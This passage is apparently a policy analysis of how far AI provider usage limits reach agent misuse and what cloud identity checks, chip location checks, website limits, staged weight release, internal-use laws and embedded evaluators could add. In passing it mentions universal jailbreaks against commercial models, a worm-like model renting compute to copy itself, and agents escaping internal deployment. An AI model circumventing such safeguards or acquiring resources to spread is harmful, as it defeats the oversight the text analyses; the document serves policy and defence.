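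R_net = Σ aᵢ·wᵢ·bᵢ·(1 − d·k) / Σ aᵢ·wᵢ

If a quarter of the blocked activity continues and remains just as dangerous, *d* is 0.25 and *k* is 1. In the invented example, the 29% then falls to 22%, and the 47% at equal risk falls to 35%.

*k* could be below 1 because a weaker model makes the activity less dangerous. At a *k* of 0.5, net reach would be 26%. But *k* could also be above 1, because the user leaves a service that could have noticed the attack, closed the account and warned the victims. In the example, self-hosting has a risk weight of 3. If all of that extra risk came from the lack of oversight, anyone who moved there would take on the higher weight, *k* would be 3, and net reach would fall to 7%. With *k* at 3, the limits would do more harm than good if more than a third of the blocked activity moved.

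A *k* of 3 is probably too high for most people. The higher weight on self-hosting would partly reflect who already self-hosts, such as attackers who want to hide. Downloading a model doesn't turn a bored teenager into that kind of attacker. A *k* of 3 is more plausible for a skilled group whose attack doesn't require the best model.

The people who move are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose casual users account for 90% of blocked activity and skilled attackers for 10%, but each group accounts for half the risk. If 10% of the casual activity and 90% of the skilled activity continue elsewhere, only 18% of blocked activity has moved, but it carries half the risk. Net reach in the example would then be 15%. A provider that counted how many blocked users gave up would greatly overestimate how well its limits were working.

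Displacement also changes over time. When open-weight models catch up with the closed model a user has lost access to, the user gives up less by switching to them. A limit that works when a model is new may therefore mostly inconvenience honest customers a year later.

### Is partial reach worth having?

Defenders of provider limits can point out that crime prevention rarely has to stop everyone to be useful, since each data theft prevented is a benefit. Many people who misuse AI have limited skill and patience, so a limit that makes them wait or pay may be enough to stop them.

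This reasoning applies to catastrophes too. Suppose ten groups each independently have a 1% chance of causing one this year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Stopping three of the groups would reduce it to 6.8%. Partial reach is therefore useful even if one success would be enough to cause a catastrophe, provided that the three groups are as dangerous as the others.

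Delay also has value, because if a new hacking ability is available only through metered services for several months, companies can fix their systems before attackers can run a similar model privately. Metered services also leave records. Anthropic was able to notify organizations that the espionage group had targeted and share what it learned with the authorities. If the group had used its own servers, no provider would have been there to do this.

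Most of these benefits, though, come from the meter and the power to close accounts, which a provider could keep while setting generous limits.

The case against relying on partial reach is that the customers whom providers can most easily restrict are probably not the ones most able to cause a disaster. In the invented example, these customers hold ordinary accounts, which make up 85% of reach. The three groups stopped in the calculation above would therefore more likely be the three least capable. If they had only a 0.1% chance each and the other seven kept their 1%, stopping them would lower the overall chance from 7.1% to 6.8%.

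Readers can also mistake a single percentage for a measure of safety. A government told that provider limits reach about half of agent activity might put off dealing with the other half, even though that half could contain most of the risk. The recorded cases would appear to support that decision, because nearly all come from services that providers monitor. As dangerous users moved to private hardware, providers would record less misuse, which could make the limits appear to be working.

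Finally, restrictions affect some people trying to reduce harm, such as security companies testing their own networks or Hugging Face studying the attack on it. Attackers have less reason than these defenders to follow the rules of whichever service they turn to next.

Low limits look worthwhile for new and unidentified accounts, where they cause honest customers little inconvenience and give monitoring more time to work. The argument for tight limits on everyone is much weaker, because they would place a greater burden on legitimate users, and the skilled attackers they were meant to stop are the most likely to have alternatives.

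## What else could reach the activity that provider limits miss?

Other companies and governments could reach some of the activity that model providers can't limit. Cloud companies can check who rents their chips, chipmakers can check where those chips are, and websites can slow or refuse an agent, whatever model it runs on. Developers can test a model before they publish its weights. Governments can require developers to report on their internal agents or to let outsiders watch them. These measures would mostly give someone information about an agent or a chance to refuse it something it needs, and few of them would cap its compute.

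Limiting large contracts and hosted open-weight models would need the fewest new mechanisms, because a company already counts the tokens and can close the account. A law could require every host to verify its customers and respond to signs of an attack, so that a careful host wouldn't lose business to a careless one. Self-hosting and internal use are harder to limit, because whoever runs the agent also controls how its use is measured.

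### Identity checks at cloud companies

A customer who rents chips gives the cloud company a name and payment details, but either could be false. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies check their largest customers as banks check theirs. The cloud company would record a customer's directors and the people who ultimately control it, verify these details against official registers, and ask what the computing power is for. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and the government could order it to stop serving them.

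Such a check could also hinder an agent that tried to rent chips for itself. Egan and Heim mention a model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires more compute to copy itself. To get through the check, such a model would have to pass as a real person or company, or find one to act for it.

A few companies could apply these checks to much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The other 29% would therefore still equal about 5.8 million H100s, enough for 725,000 servers with eight chips each. An attacker needs only one of these servers, though not all of them are for rent.

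*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what cloud companies know about their customers, partly through interviews with six of them. The table applies its findings to agents.

| Information | Does the cloud company collect it? | What it shows about an agent | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Who is paying | Much of it |
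| Type of chip and hours rented | Yes | The most compute the agent could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Probably whether a large job is training or inference | Yes, but the job would probably run less efficiently |
| How busy each chip is | Some companies do | The same, in more detail | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, model and data | No | Which model is running and what it is doing | It is private by default |

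A cloud company can easily close an account, but it can't refuse a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Researchers have trained classifiers that identify types of AI workload from technical measurements with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice.

The problem would be worse for rare attacks. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 rentals were attacks and a classifier recognized them with the same 95% accuracy, which those experiments didn't test. It would flag nine or ten of the attacks and about 5,000 legitimate rentals, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

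### A threshold set for training

Egan and Heim wanted detailed checks only for customers using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, and they left inference for later work. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a US executive order required developers to report a training run.

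A cloud company can measure this in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours rented:

H = n × t

The training run comes to 129.6 million chip-hours. An attack that kept eight H100s busy for 15.4 hours, the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, would use 123 chip-hours, about a millionth of that. At that rate, the eight chips would take roughly 1,850 years to reach the training threshold.

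The government could lower the threshold, but that would remove the main reason to expect low costs, which is that so few customers would qualify. The banking precedent is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. American regulators also failed to enforce the reporting rules for more than a decade. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to much more reporting, but also to more customers splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 threshold.

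Someone renting chips could split an order among several companies in the same way. The companies could detect this by comparing customer lists, though US antitrust law may restrict what competitors share. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. It works only if the customer gives both companies the same identity.

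They also mention a tiered version, with a light check for everyone who rents computing infrastructure and a detailed one above the threshold. The light check seems more useful against agents. It would give investigators a name and make it harder for a banned customer to return, though it wouldn't detect an attack. A criminal with a stolen identity or an employee's login could still pass.

In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers in early 2024. The executive order on AI that supported this approach has since been revoked, but cloud companies still keep billing records for their own purposes.

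Privacy is the main objection to going further. Egan and Heim think that requiring cloud companies to inspect customers' work would provoke a conflict like Apple's with the FBI in 2016. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which uses secure hardware to hide customers' data even from the company itself. The same hardware might one day let customers prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest. For now, a scheme that records only names and chip-hours protects privacy fairly well, but those records don't distinguish a drug company's agents from an attacker's. A stricter scheme in one country could also lead customers to use providers in another.

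### Location checks on chips

The United States is close to requiring location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use a mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, such as China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) allowed several methods, including inspections, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" location checks.

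In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and the signal travels at *v* kilometers a second, the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The check has to confirm that the reply comes from that chip.

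The chip industry has given conflicting answers about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment. Dorsey, arguing for the bill in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), says the method's developers have already demonstrated it on H100s.

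A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century. The same week, Nvidia said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track their chips for government audits.

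Location checks would do little about self-hosted agents in general. They would show that a chip was in Singapore, for example, but not who was using it or for what. They don't apply to chips that stay in the United States, so they wouldn't affect an American criminal. They could make it harder for Chinese companies or the Chinese state to collect smuggled chips, which matters more for training and for running large numbers of agents than for a single attack.

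The rules may also take effect late. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version gives the government up to a year to impose them and covers chips exported or transferred abroad after that. Chips that a foreign owner already has and keeps would apparently be exempt. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled in each of the next two years, the total would reach 180 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, including those in the United States. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knew the date could hide evidence beforehand.

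Governments can regulate how chips are used after they are sold. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 does this for some data centers abroad. An operator may need a license before it uses chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company based in China. Renting one server to a customer for a weekend is unlikely to count as significant. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would extend the department's authority over remote use.

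A chip could in principle measure usage as well as location. Heim and colleagues note that AI chips contain counters that record the instructions they carry out, and the manufacturer's software can read these counters. A government could require owners to report the totals. This would come closest to a usage meter on a self-hosted agent but would also provoke the strongest privacy objection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that ping-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That claim is plausible for location alone, but it would be harder to defend for a system that told a government how much every company used its chips. The methods listed in the July 2025 draft don't count usage.

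### Websites, payment services and tools

An agent that works over the internet depends on other people's services, even if it runs on its owner's hardware. Websites and software services can limit its requests, payment companies can limit its purchases, and the target of an attack can lock an account after several wrong passwords. These controls work the same way for all five channels. Each operator sees what the agent does on its own service, but not the agent's tokens or reasoning.

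Existing limits usually apply to each visitor separately, so they work poorly against groups. The 40 or so agents that searched Epoch AI's website in October together made roughly 200 requests a minute. A limit of ten a minute for each visitor wouldn't have slowed them, because each agent averaged five. A limit of 60 a minute for the whole group would have stretched their search from three hours to ten. To apply that limit, Epoch AI would have had to know that the agents belonged together.

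*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers three ways to provide this kind of information: identifiers that show others an agent is involved, monitoring while the agent works, and logs that investigators can read later. A website could use identifiers to find out who was responsible for 40 agents, then limit them together or complain to their owner. This would have been useful with Trajectory Labs, a legitimate company whose agents went too far, but a criminal would leave the identifier out or copy someone else's.

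Websites could refuse any agent without an identifier, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser may look like a person. Stricter checks would require human visitors to prove who they are, which would reduce everyone's privacy. Logs also raise privacy concerns, because an agent that handles someone's email and shopping leaves a detailed record of that person's life.

Limits on particular actions have fewer drawbacks. A bank can ask its customer to approve a large payment, and a software project can have a person review new code. Human review stopped AISI's test agent from getting malicious code into an open-source project. Such controls are already common and protect against human attackers too. They can't stop an agent that works offline, and an attacker inside a badly protected network may never encounter them.

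### Testing before release

The developer of an open-weight model can test it for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, and withhold them if the results are bad. The tests have to allow for how much compute users might use. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, proposes running dangerous-capability tests at the largest inference budget that a deployed model will have. The provider of a closed model can set that maximum, but an open-weight model has none. A server processing 5,000 tokens a second gets through about 13 billion in a month, roughly 5,000 times the 2.5 million per task that AISI allowed in its narrow cyber tests of open-weight models.

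A developer that isn't sure can release the model in stages. It could sell access through its own API first, watch for misuse, and publish the weights later. During the first stage it could still fix problems or close accounts. If it waits *D* months and a competitor publishes an equally capable model after *s* months, the delay to self-hosters is only

G = min(D, s)

If a developer waited three months to release its weights but a competitor published a comparable model after one month, the wait would gain only one month. Staged release is therefore much more useful for the leading open-weight developer than for one that is catching up.

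People in the AI industry disagree about whether governments should go further and forbid some releases. An industry letter in July 2026 opposed banning open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports both sides of the wider argument. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to the July attack, and its head, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more.

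Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks this overstates the benefit to defenders. He says a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defenses. He believes the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused no offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test.

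Refusals are weak evidence for either side, though, since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and can often get around a closed model's. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix their models for everyone, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. Companies have also released separate tools, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These help businesses that install them, but attackers won't install them.

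A ban on publishing weights in one country would have a limited effect. A US ban would stop Amazon from releasing a successor to Ergo, but it wouldn't remove the stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from anyone's server. It would also deprive law-abiding defenders of that successor. The case for withholding weights is stronger when a model would give attackers an ability that no published model offers.

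At present, developers mostly decide for themselves. A voluntary White House program reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. According to Graham Webster of Stanford University, China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

### What laws require of internal use

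Several laws now require AI developers to assess and report on the risks of their internal models. None of the laws in the table limits how much compute an internal agent may use.

| Law | Status | Main duties that bear on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties began in August 2025; developers choose whether to sign the code | Assess risks throughout a model's life; protect against theft or sabotage by insiders and models; report serious incidents |
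| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Publish a plan that covers internal use; send regulators confidential risk summaries, normally every three months; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report; register with the state every two years |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed in Congress | Give the government code, training data and weights on request |

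Delaney and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws set no minimum standard for a developer's plan. The developer has to describe its precautions and follow them. It doesn't have to include a limit on inference compute, but if it does, it has to keep to that limit.

A developer that has signed the European code must reassess a model when certain changes occur, including a rise in inference compute, but it can still use the extra compute after the assessment. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk ignores inference, so it can miss a capable model. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, around a third of the threshold, but matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 by reasoning for longer.

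Caparelli Piochi would have providers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow for each call to a model. Regulators would learn more from that than from training compute, but an agent makes many calls, and a thousand calls of 50,000 tokens each add up to 50 million tokens. The declaration would be of little use here unless it covered the whole task, or a group of agents working together.

### Why internal models can escape these laws

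*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in these frameworks: their scope is unclear, assessments go out of date, and regulators lack independent information.

The scope of laws on internal use is unclear because a company can use a model for research and everyday work at the same time. California and New York require a developer to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the term. The proposed federal act would forbid a developer that hadn't complied from deploying its model, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't apply to a model the company kept to itself. Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers most internal use, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service for itself. Delaney and colleagues find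 this less clear.

Assessments go out of date because a company can change an internal model every day. It can train the model on the company's code, give it new tools or connect it to other agents. Each change may be too small to require a new assessment, and the company usually decides for itself whether one is required. The July attack on Hugging Face took less than a week, so a quarterly report could only have described it afterwards.

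The last gap, developers' internal use, is the hardest to close because a regulator learns about an internal model mainly from its developer, while customers, journalists and researchers can examine a model that is on sale. The proposed federal act would let the government demand detailed information, but officials would first need to know which company to ask. New York's register will identify the companies, though not the models they run. California protects certain employees who report dangers, and an employee may be the only person able to show that a company's summary is false.

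Kwon and Casper suggest that cumulative inference compute could trigger legal duties, because it is harder to manipulate than words such as "extensively". They warn that it might not track risk closely. A rough calculation supports both points. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so *T* tokens take

C ≈ 2 × N × T

operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters. For a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow 48 trillion tokens. If 30,000 agents worked at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace on Zero Energy, they would reach it in two weeks, or later if many of the tokens came from a cache. It would clearly identify extensive use. But if the 1,200 agents in the July incident used 12 billion tokens between them, they would have reached only a four-thousandth of it.

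Cloud companies could independently check some of these totals. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so Amazon, Microsoft and others know how many chip-hours each has bought. A regulator could compare the cloud companies' records with the developer's report. Heim and colleagues say a developer shouldn't escape oversight by calling its work internal. Google and Meta own most of their chips, so an outsider would need access to those companies' records. Anthropic also rents a data center from xAI, which may be poorly suited to checking Anthropic's use because the two compete.

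### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. It isn't clear whether either company has any in place yet. Kwon and Casper compare the arrangement to nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

Evaluators of this kind could learn much more than a regulator who reads quarterly summaries. They could check whether a company followed its own plan, ask staff about unusual behavior, examine a model the company never intends to sell, and question a large token budget before an experiment begins. How much they achieve will depend on what the companies let them see and do. The outside investigators of the July attack, for example, depended on OpenAI for both compute and access.

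The cost looks manageable for a large developer. A permanent team that used compute at the same rate as those investigators would need about $24 million worth a year, plus salaries and the company's own time. Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle, since the evaluators would know the company's most valuable secrets. Evaluators who depend on the company for future work may also hesitate to criticize it.

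A draft law, the FRONTIER Act, would make such access compulsory. Kasanmascheff reports that the bill, by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would apply to developers of the most powerful models if they had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in three years. Independent assessors would work on site with access to internal models and staff. Developers would choose the assessors at first, and the Commerce Department would choose them once enough were licensed. If an assessor found a serious weakness and the company didn't fix it, the department could hold a hearing and then order the company to act. This would give an outsider power over internal agents that a voluntary evaluator lacks, but the hearing would take far longer than an attack.

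### Which measure reaches which channel?

The table shows what each measure could add in the four channels that provider limits miss or barely constrain.

| Measure | Large contracts | Hosted open weights | Self-hosting | Internal use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and records at cloud companies | Little | Identify hosts that rent chips | Identify people who rent chips, but not owners | Independent totals for developers that rent | Billing records exist; wider checks are proposals |
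| Location checks on chips | Nothing | Little | Make smuggling harder | Little | US bill close to passing; Nvidia has announced its own requirement |
| Limits at websites, payment services and tools | Slow or block online actions | Same | Same, but not offline work | Same, if an agent gets out | Ordinary limits are common; shared agent identifiers are a proposal |
| Testing and staged release | Nothing | Keep dangerous models from other hosts | Delay or prevent access to the weights | Nothing | Mostly the developer's choice |
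| Laws on internal use | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Risk assessments and reports, with no compute cap | Applies in the EU and California; New York follows in January |
| Evaluators inside developers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Direct observation, with little power to stop agents | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI; a draft US law would require it |
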